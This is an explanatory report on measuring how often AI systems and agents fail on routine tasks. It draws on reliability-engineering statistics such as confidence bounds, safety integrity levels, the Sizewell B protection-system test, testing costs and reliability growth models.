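# How Often AI Systems Fail on Easy Tasks: Measuring Reliability Floors

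## What a claim about reliability says

Reliability engineering studies how often things fail and how to make them fail less. It took shape around military electronics in the 1940s and 1950s, and engineers now apply it to aircraft, reactors, trains and the software that controls them. Reliability, its central quantity, is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated number of demands or period of use, under stated conditions. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have mostly ranked language models, and the agents built on them (programs in which a model acts through software tools), by capability, meaning what a system can achieve on hard tasks. They usually report it as an average score or a best attempt. A high score on hard problems doesn't show how often the same system gets an easy one wrong. In this report, easy or routine tasks are clearly specified and well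 below the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the system usually completes. These are the tasks people most want to hand over without checking each result.

Suppose two systems process invoices, and each gets 95% of a test set right. System A fails only on invoices in a foreign currency, which make up 5% of the test set, and it fails on all of them. System B has a 5% chance of failing on any invoice, regardless of its contents. A user who knows about A's weakness can send the foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let A process the rest unchecked. B's user can't predict which invoices will fail, and so must check them all or accept the errors. However, running B three times and taking the majority answer reduces its error rate to about 0.7%, provided the errors are independent. Repeating A doesn't help, because it fails on foreign-currency invoices every time.

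So systems with the same score may need quite different handling. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that accuracy alone does not distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate. This is one of their reasons for measuring 15 models at Princeton University. A's advantage depends on somebody having noticed the pattern. If nobody has, a firm that starts trading abroad will not expect the failures.

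### Demands and the operational profile

A demand is one occasion when a system has to do its job. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor gets a demand when the reactor drifts towards an unsafe state. For a chatbot, a demand is a question, and for a coding agent it may be a whole bug fix. The failure probability per demand, $p$, is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in practice.

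Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the failure probability for conventional programs, which turn a given input into the same output every time. Each input is then either always handled correctly or never, and chance enters only through which input turns up. Language models usually sample their output, so the same input can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A slightly more general formula covers both:

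$$p = \sum_d P(d)\, q(d)$$

Here $P(d)$ is the probability that input $d$ occurs in use, and $q(d)$ is the probability that the system fails on it. For a conventional program $q(d)$ is 0 or 1, as it is for System A, while System B has $q(d) = 0.05$ on every input. If 40% of an importer's invoices are foreign, A's failure probability rises to 40% and B's stays at 5%. At a purely domestic firm, A never fails.

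This is why Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insist that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. They note that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. Ladkin and Littlewood give an example in which even a small difference between environments matters. A specific combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, where its critical function routinely fails. The supplier's operating records contain no runs in that mode because nobody thought them relevant. If the buyer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail there despite having no recorded failures, even though the old and new input distributions agree at every other point. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the two distributions have to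 be identical, not just similar.

No chatbot can strictly meet that condition, because its users' questions change from month to month, but the profile is still usable as an approximation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a distribution over types of task, such as coding, summarization and factual questions, and points to OpenAI's statistics on how people use ChatGPT as a source of data. A benchmark also has a profile, which is the mix of questions its makers chose. Its score can mislead when read as a forecast for users with a different mix.

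The choice of unit also needs care. Engineers count failures per hour for functions that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a household fuse has both a continuous function, carrying current, and an on-demand one, breaking the circuit. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may suit flight-control electronics better than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. If earlier events in a session affect an AI system's next answer, the input is the whole sequence since the last reset, and the natural demand is the session rather than the single message. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% per step has a failure rate of about 9.5% per 100-step task, if failures are independent and it has no chance to recover.

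### What counts as a failure, under which conditions, on what evidence

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope, and evidence.

The definition of failure can change $p$ by a large factor. Pan and colleagues count wrong results, unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures, along with correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. They count a case as a success if the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or passes the case to a person. Not everyone will want those rules. If a system handles 90 invoices correctly, declines 8 for good reason and gets 2 wrong, its failure rate is 2% by their rules, but 10% for an office that needed all 100 done.

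How often a system fails is separate from how severe its failures are. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, contrasts a car engine that cuts out on starting with a wheel that comes off at speed. Both are failures, but only the lost wheel is dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that a reliable system can be unsafe if its few failures are catastrophic. A system that fails often can still be safe if each failure leaves it in a harmless state.

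The operating envelope covers the intended users, the distribution of inputs, the tools the system relies on and the amount of change its operators expect. The evidence consists of tests before release and monitoring afterwards. According to Pan and colleagues, when someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, the earlier evidence is out of date for the affected parts, which need testing again. Such changes are common in AI services, so a long failure-free record may come mostly from versions that are no longer in use.

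Evidence also depends on the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. The standard mathematics assumes that the grader detects every failure and raises no false alarms, a condition that Ladkin and Littlewood state explicitly. A grader that misses half of all failures halves the estimated failure rate, and extra runs don't correct this error.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

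A worst case can mean the input, out of all possible prompts, on which the system does worst. If a system fails on any input, this worst case is failure, so the interesting question is whether somebody can find that input and exploit it. This is a security question, and security work normally starts from an explicit model of the attacker, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out.

People also use the phrase for the worst class of routine inputs, such as foreign invoices for System A. These inputs come from ordinary users, not attackers. An overall failure rate can hide how often the system fails on such a class. A system that fails on 0.1% of all demands may fail on 10% of a class that makes up 1% of its use.

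The worst case can also mean the highest failure rate that is plausible given the data. A system that passes all 50 tests has an observed failure rate of zero. But a system that fails 5% of the time would pass 50 tests in a row about 8% of the time, so the perfect record doesn't rule out a failure rate of 5%.

The reliability floor is the lowest success rate consistent with the evidence for a stated class of tasks, at a stated confidence. The class is the routine one on which the system does worst. The floor doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so a system with a high floor on routine work may still be easy to fool on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude attacks from their measurements, which cover natural variation and incidental faults.

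### Confidence bounds and priors

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure probability $p$ that is consistent with the test results at a stated confidence level, such as 95%. At 95% confidence, it is the largest value of $p$ for which a system would have at least a 5% chance of doing as well as the tested system did. The floor is one minus the bound. For 50 passes out of 50, the bound is 5.8%, so the floor is 94.2%. Higher confidence gives a looser bound, which rises to 8.8% for the same 50 passes at 99%.

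At 95% confidence, the procedure above gives too low a bound in at most one case in 20. Ladkin and Littlewood explain the confidence level as something stronger, a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Most people want to read it that way, but the chance that a particular system meets its limit also depends on how likely that was before the test.

In Bayesian statistics, that starting point is called the prior. It is the probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about $p$ before the test, and the results then update it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. An assessor who starts with every bias equally likely estimates the chance of heads at 0.33. Another, whose belief in a fair coin is worth 100 earlier flips, half of them heads, estimates it at 0.48. The ten flips don't settle which estimate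 is better. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with a set of priors and report the range of answers. The prior affects the estimate more when failures are rare, because a typical test then produces few or none.

### Why small rates matter

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each demand, independently, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ demands is $1-(1-p)^n$.

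| Failure probability per demand | At least one failure in 100 demands | At least one failure in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

The three rows correspond to scores of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, which would be hard to tell apart on most benchmarks but are very different in use. If 100 people in an office each send 20 requests a working day, they send 10,000 in a five-day week. At a 1% failure rate they should expect about 100 failures a week, and at 0.01% about one. Whether one failure a week is tolerable depends on its consequences, which is why industries with dangerous equipment specify a tolerable failure rate in advance.

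The main general standard for this is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It concerns safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, and sorts the requirements on them into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (1997) defines the levels by failures per demand for functions that act occasionally, and by dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use:

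| Level | Average failure probability per demand | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to below $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to below $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to below $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to below $10^{-8}$ |

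A SIL 4 function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below $10^{-5}$, but that figure is the lower limit of the per-demand band. The IEC text sets $10^{-5}$ per demand and $10^{-9}$ per hour as the lowest failure targets for any single system, on the grounds that relatively complex systems could not then do better.

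A system that gets 99% of routine tasks right would sit at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 if each of its errors counted as a failure of a safety function. Most errors in office work are not safety failures, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes that the SIL figures apply to complete safety functions, including hardware, and that the standard sets no explicit figure for software. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the software still inherits a requirement, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated that software meets it.

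*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, grades failure conditions by their effects. A catastrophic condition, which would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane, must be "extremely improbable", with a probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. The limit is on the order of $10^{-7}$ for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and $10^{-5}$ for major ones.

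The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the billion comes from. The aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, the chance of even one such failure is about 0.1. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they find the requirement reasonable, however hard it is to verify.

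Besides a low probability of catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure be able to cause one, however unlikely that failure is. It generally regards a quantitative analysis alone as insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

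## Failure-free tests and the number of trials they need

Passing 50 out of 50 trials is enough to support SIL 1, the loosest of the IEC 61508 levels, at 95% confidence. Each stricter level needs about ten times as many trials as the level below it. The exact numbers come from a short calculation that engineers have used to plan tests of reactor protection software.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, regardless of what happened on earlier demands. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to show that $p$ is below a target $p_0$ has to guard against a system that misses the target and passes by luck. The system most likely to do this is one that only just misses, with $p = p_0$. So the tester chooses $n$ large enough that even this system would pass with a probability of at most $\alpha$, which is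 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

For a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 passes.

When $p_0$ is small, $\ln(1-p_0) \approx -p_0$, and the formula simplifies to $n \approx \ln(1/\alpha)/p_0$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is almost exactly 3, so $p$ is below $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure. This is known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, note that the approximation is conservative. For 50 passes it gives 6%, slightly above the exact 5.8%.

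| Target for $p$ | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about half as many tests again, but a target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating control policies that a computer has learned by trial and error, treats these choices separately. The confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample, and the target reflects how much risk the user will tolerate. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, 45 failure-free test episodes are enough.

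*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same statistics to a language-model system that turns written descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering models. In 604 combinations of a prompt and a language model, 309 first drafts (51%) conformed to the required format. After revision guided by a conformance check, all 604 did. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/604, or about 0.5%. This bound applies only to this kind of prompt and this mixture of four models, and it doesn't count outputs that conform but misrepresent what the user described as failures.

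A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If $p$ is 1 in 2,000, half the target of 1 in 1,000, the system gets through 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. Even a system ten times better than the target fails the test about one time in four. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and running more tests. With $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\alpha$:

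$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* uses. For a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, a tester can require either no failures in 4,603 demands or at most three in 10,042. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes the shorter test 63% of the time and the longer one 98% of the time. The tester must choose one before seeing any results.

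### The Sizewell B test

Safety regulators rarely accept software with a known fault, even one that seldom causes a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out what this means for testing. Their example was the primary protection system of a nuclear reactor, which Bishop and Povyakalo identify as Sizewell B in England. Its software had to recognize dangerous conditions from sensor readings, shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state.

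The target was a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 demands. This was modest for a reactor because the plant had other defences, notably a simple backup system without software. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the original requirement was 1 in 10,000. The experts who weighed the evidence from development, code analysis and ordinary testing agreed that it supported 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. When engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, they found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

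Licensing relied on qualitative arguments, and the utility company volunteered a statistical test as a separate demonstration. The test plan called for 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, somewhat more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. Littlewood mentions a test of 46,000 demands at Sizewell, but Littlewood and Wright give the number as 5,000, as do Bishop and Povyakalo. To generate a demand, the testers drew a type of accident, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, according to how often each type was expected. They then drew the details, such as the size and location of the break.

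A protection system suits the formula unusually well. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that operators reset it after each shutdown, so every demand starts from the same state and one result doesn't influence the next. If the response doesn't depend on how long the system has been waiting, testers can also run the demands without the long gaps between real emergencies. Success is easy to judge because the right response to every simulated accident is to shut down.

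Other software fits less well. Ladkin considers an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours on record, which a client wants to treat as independent hours of evidence. But the system's chance of failing in the next moment changes as it runs. It is almost zero just after start-up and certain microseconds before an inevitable crash, so the hours are not interchangeable. Treating each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial solves this problem, but then hardly any two trials have the same input, and Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution. An agent that keeps notes between tasks, or works in a mailbox that fills up, raises similar problems unless the testers reset the notes or mailbox before each task.

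A failure-free record can also depend on hidden conditions. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free operation with good GPS reception would not have revealed that dependence.

### Deciding that there were no failures

A larger test on a research reactor shows how much can depend on the judgement that nothing failed. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested a control system of the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They drew accident sequences from the reactor's existing risk assessment and simulated the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows. They then fed 10,000 such scenarios to the actual hardware and software as electrical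 signals and checked whether the system ordered a shutdown in time.

They concluded that the software had never failed, which puts its failure probability below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but some of the test results were ambiguous. In a first run of all 10,000 scenarios, many results were hard to explain, and in one case the system seemed not to order a shutdown. The team couldn't reproduce this case and attributed it to the test equipment. They changed the set-up and the scoring and ran everything again. This time 45 shutdown signals came late and 16 early. After the team corrected for inaccuracies in the modules that convert the signals, only four early ones remained, which they also attributed to the hardware.

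Their explanation is plausible, but the estimated failure probability depends heavily on it. The estimate is 4.6 in 1,000 if the 45 late signals count as failures, and 1 in 10,000 if there were no failures.

A language model that samples its output can fail on an input once and succeed on the next try, so a failure that doesn't recur has to count unless there is separate evidence that the test equipment was at fault. With conventional software, a failure that doesn't recur on the same input is itself a reason to suspect the equipment.

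### What to require after a failure

If the Sizewell software had failed during its test, the utility would have had to repair it. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and make it pass the same test. The regulator considered this conservative, since the software would get no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright show that the proposal isn't always conservative, because it also disregards the failure. Given enough attempts, a system will eventually pass whatever its failure probability, even if nobody repairs anything. If $p$ is exactly 1 in 1,000, the system has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 demands in a row on any one attempt, and a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 69 attempts. Failed attempts average only about 950 demands, because each one stops at the first failure.

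Their alternative counts the failures. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $j$ failures in $N$ demands, the probability density of $p$ is proportional to $p^j(1-p)^{N-j}$. The system passes once the probability that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000 reaches at least 99%. Only the total numbers of failures and demands matter, so the assessor can calculate in advance how many demands are required for each number of failures. The middle column of this table gives the results, each one less than the classical calculation requires. The right-hand column is for a stricter rule described below.

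| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Suppose the software fails for the first time on demand 1,200. With one failure, the required total is 6,635 demands, so the repaired version must handle another 5,435 without failing. (The article gives 5,335, a subtraction error.) If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has had 3,700 in all and needs 4,702 more.

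The number of further demands needed depends heavily on when the software fails. After a failure on the first demand, it needs 6,634 further demands, about 2,000 more than in the original test. After a failure on demand 4,602, the last one planned, it needs only 2,033. A failure on demand 2,033 requires as many further demands as the original test. For any earlier failure, repeating the original test is too lenient, because failing so soon is evidence that the system is poor.

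At Sizewell it was convenient to run the demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. Testers who do this can't stop at the first failure, because the demands run so far aren't a random sample. They have to finish all 4,602, and if exactly one fails, the next test has 2,033 demands. Anyone who runs an AI benchmark category by category faces the same restriction.

Extending a test after each failure weakens the 99% confidence in its classical sense. A system with $p$ exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing without a failure. Its chance of passing at some stage rises to about 1.6% if the rule permits one failure, and to about 2% if it permits two. This is still far better than repeating the original test without limit.

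All these totals assume that a repair leaves $p$ unchanged, which is pessimistic if the repair works. Littlewood and Wright defend the assumption by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to $p$. The little data available suggests that some software faults cause failures several orders of magnitude more often than others, and that some hardly ever cause them. Reliability growth models do account for the effect of repairs, by extrapolating from the faults already fixed.

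But a repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule doesn't cover this. Littlewood recommends counting only the failure-free demands since the last repair. An assessor who worries about both problems could require whichever test is longer, which means at least 4,602 demands after any repair, and more if the failure came early. This seems sensible for agents too, because a developer who edits the prompt after a failure may fix that case and change the agent's behaviour on many others.

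### From an upper bound to a prediction

Passing the test doesn't mean that one can treat $p$ as if it were 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1% chance that it is higher, perhaps much higher. Littlewood and Wright argue that users of a safety system want to know something else, namely how likely it is to get through a given number of future demands. With the uniform prior, the chance of no failure in the next $m$ demands after $N$ successes is

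$$\frac{N+1}{N+1+m}$$

After 4,602 successes, the probability of no failures in the next 1,000 demands is 82%. It reaches 99% only for the next 46 demands, the requirement in the right-hand column above. Under this rule, a single failure raises the total from 4,602 to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on demand 4,602, the repaired software needs another 4,627, so a failure always makes the next test longer than the original. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule for safety systems.

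Littlewood and Strigini had earlier derived a similar result for systems that run continuously. Let $\lambda$ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and treat all rates as equally likely before the test. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability density of $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives a further $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over all rates gives

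$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. For a 90% chance, the failure-free record has to be nine times as long as the period ahead, and for 99%, 99 times.

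This answer depends on which prior is used to represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini call their own prior rather unrealistic. Chu and colleagues use a uniform prior for $p$ but mention the Jeffreys prior as an alternative. It puts more weight on very low and very high failure probabilities, and would lower their 95% bound from about 3 to about 1.9 in 10,000. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) provides formulas that include prior assumptions and the distribution of inputs, so an assessor can adjust the estimate when the assumed distribution changes. None of these refinements can substitute for a billion hours of testing that have not been done.

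A strong prior can justify a claim of high reliability after a short failure-free test, but the claim then rests almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor would have had to put this chance at 45.8% before the test. The 1,000 hours raise it by about four percentage points.

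A developer might justify such a strong belief by pointing to a method that has always worked before. If the assessor knows nothing else about the method, $n$ successes in $n$ projects give an expected chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that it will succeed again. Ten successes give 92%, which is far from certainty. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Some later methods need only a few defensible beliefs from the assessor, and use the least favourable prior that fits them.

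### Life tests that would take a million years

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, converted such requirements into calendar time. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their example is a system that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. It would run for $10^{10}$ hours on average before failing. If testers run $n$ copies side by side and replace any that fail, they expect to see $r$ failures after $\mu r/n$ hours, where $\mu$ is the average time to failure. For a single failure:

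| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight computers were very expensive. A failure-free demonstration would take longer than the times in the table because, by the rule of three, it needs three times the average time to failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

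There is an exception, however, which they work out in the same article. Suppose a system receives $K$ inputs per hour and may fail with probability $P$ in a mission of $t$ hours. It receives $Kt$ inputs during the mission, so each may fail with a probability of about $P/(Kt)$. If testing one input takes a time $R$, the expected time to the first failure is

$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}$$

With the same requirement as before and 0.1 seconds per test, testing a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would take 1.14 million years. It would take 31.7 years at one input an hour, 1.32 years at one a day, and 16 days at one a month. A rarely used system can have a higher failure probability per demand and still meet the same requirement per mission, and testers can run through its demands much faster than they would occur in use.

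Butler and Finelli thought this was of little help for the systems they studied. The application fixes $K$, and engineers can't slow down a flight control system to make it easier to test. Systems with fewer inputs also tend to take longer over each one. Someone or something also has to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

### Running many copies of an agent

An agent that processes invoices may get a new one every few minutes, and testers can run thousands of copies of it without building thousands of machines. The exception therefore applies to many agents much better than to flight software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier article after 20 years and observe that faster computers have also made very extensive simulated testing of conventional software feasible. The University of Bristol's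 *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a model that estimates reliability from software running on simulated hardware, which might allow very many tests at once.

The lowest failure rate that parallel testing can establish depends on how long each run takes and what it costs. The table below assumes 1,000 copies running day and night, and compares a ten-second question costing one cent with a ten-minute agent task costing one dollar. These times and prices are illustrative, and the results scale in proportion. All figures are for 95% confidence with no failures, and exclude the cost of grading.

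| Target for $p$ | Runs needed | Short questions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 seconds, $30 | 30 minutes, $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 minutes, $300 | 5 hours, $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 50 minutes, $3,000 | 2 days, $300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 8 hours, $30,000 | 3 weeks, $3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 year, $30 million | 57 years, $3 billion |

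On these assumptions, a small company could test an agent against a target of 1 failure in 1,000, and a large one could test against 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in a million. Testing against 1 in a billion isn't feasible for agent tasks. Running more copies at once would shorten the 57 years but wouldn't reduce the total cost.

A requirement for a period of use can be converted in the same way. Suppose an office gives its agent 20 tasks a day on 250 days a year, or 5,000 tasks a year, and wants a 99% chance of a year without a failure. Under the uniform prior, this takes 99 failure-free runs for every task ahead, or about 495,000 runs. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test takes three and a half days and costs about half a million dollars. That may be more than the office would pay, but a developer with many such customers could spread the cost among them.

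There is no general limit to what testing can establish. The failure probability an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget. Other authors have often cited Littlewood and Strigini for a general limit, typically a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand, but Littlewood and Strigini deny in their later article that they set any such figure.

They add that once computing is cheap, other doubts matter more, especially about whether the test set-up and the grader can be trusted. Grading is also a practical obstacle. A person who needs five minutes to check a run would spend about 2,500 hours, well over a working year, on the 29,956 runs for a target of 1 in 10,000. For 1 in a million, it would take about 140 working years. Tests on that scale need an automatic grader, and the calculation has to account for the grader's errors and any dependence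 between runs.

The testers also need enough different tasks. The formula counts independent demands from the operational profile, so a target of 1 in a million requires about three million fresh draws from real use or a very good simulation of it. Running 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each produces the same number of runs but mainly measures how the agent does on those tasks. If none of them is an invoice in a foreign currency, a system that fails on every such invoice could still pass all three million runs.

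## Models of how reliability improves as faults are fixed

The stopping rule for the Sizewell software assumes that repairs leave the failure probability unchanged. Developers expect repairs to make software fail less often, and they would like reliability estimates to reflect that. Reliability growth models describe statistically how the failure rate falls as developers find and fix faults. For software, these models date from the early 1970s, and by 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered them the most mature way to assess software dependability.

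The models use records of repeated testing and repair. A tester runs the program until it fails, a developer finds and repairs the fault, and the tester continues with new inputs. If the repairs work, the gaps between failures tend to get longer. A model fitted to those gaps estimates the failure rate after the latest repair.

### Four models

Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate, $n$ the number of failures so far, and $\mu(t)$ the expected number of failures by time $t$. Each failure is followed by a repair. Time can also be measured as a count of demands.

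The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program starts with $N$ faults, which all cause failures at the same rate $\phi$. Every repair removes one fault and adds none:

$$\lambda = \phi\,(N-n)$$

A program with ten faults, each causing 0.01 failures an hour, starts at 0.1 failures an hour. Each repair lowers the rate by 0.01, so the program stops failing after the tenth repair.

The Goel–Okumoto model also has equal faults and perfect repairs, but the number of faults is random, with mean $a$. Each fault shows itself at rate $b$:

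$$\mu(t) = a\,(1-e^{-bt}), \qquad \lambda(t) = ab\,e^{-bt}$$

Since $\lambda = b(a-\mu)$, the rate again falls by a fixed amount per expected failure, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model.

In the Musa–Okumoto model, each repair reduces the failure rate by a fixed proportion, so early repairs help more than late ones:

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}, \qquad \mu(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta t)$$

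Here $\lambda_0$ is the initial rate and $\theta$ determines how much each repair helps. The model has no last fault, so failures continue forever, at longer and longer intervals.

The power law is older than the other three and comes from hardware. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in the 1960s that cumulative failures plotted against operating time often form a straight line on logarithmic scales. Crow, at the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this into a statistical model in which failures arrive at random with a steadily changing rate:

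$$\mu(t) = \alpha t^{\beta}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \alpha\beta\, t^{\beta-1}$$

The system is improving if $\beta$ is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1. This model makes no assumption about individual faults, so it can describe a system whose repairs sometimes fail, as long as the overall trend continues.

All four models need test inputs that resemble real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests meant to estimate reliability from tests meant to expose faults, which favour difficult and suspicious cases. A growth curve fitted to results from fault-exposing tests describes how that testing went, and may have little to do with what users experience.

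### Fitting a curve by hand

Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at several points. These are five of their ten rows, in the time units of the original:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
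| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

The power law is the easiest model to fit, because two points determine it. Taking the first and last rows,

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(130/40)}{\ln(74{,}364/6{,}380)} = \frac{1.179}{2.456} = 0.48$$

and $\alpha = 40/6{,}380^{0.48} = 0.60$. The curve gives 99 failures at time 42,015, where there were 100, but only 70 at time 20,567, where there were 80. The mean time to the next failure is $1/\lambda = t/(\beta\mu)$, which comes to 1,192 at the end of the test, somewhat above the table's 1,054.

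The mean time to failure grows in proportion to $t^{0.52}$, where $t$ is total test time, so making it ten times longer takes over 80 times as much total testing. In the data, total test time grew by a factor of 11.7 while the mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of model. Suppose the developers want a mean time to failure of 10,000. Curves drawn through the first and last mean times in the table give very different answers:

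| Model | Further test time needed |
|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda or Goel–Okumoto | about 81,000 |
| Musa–Okumoto | about 620,000 |
| Power law | about 5.2 million |

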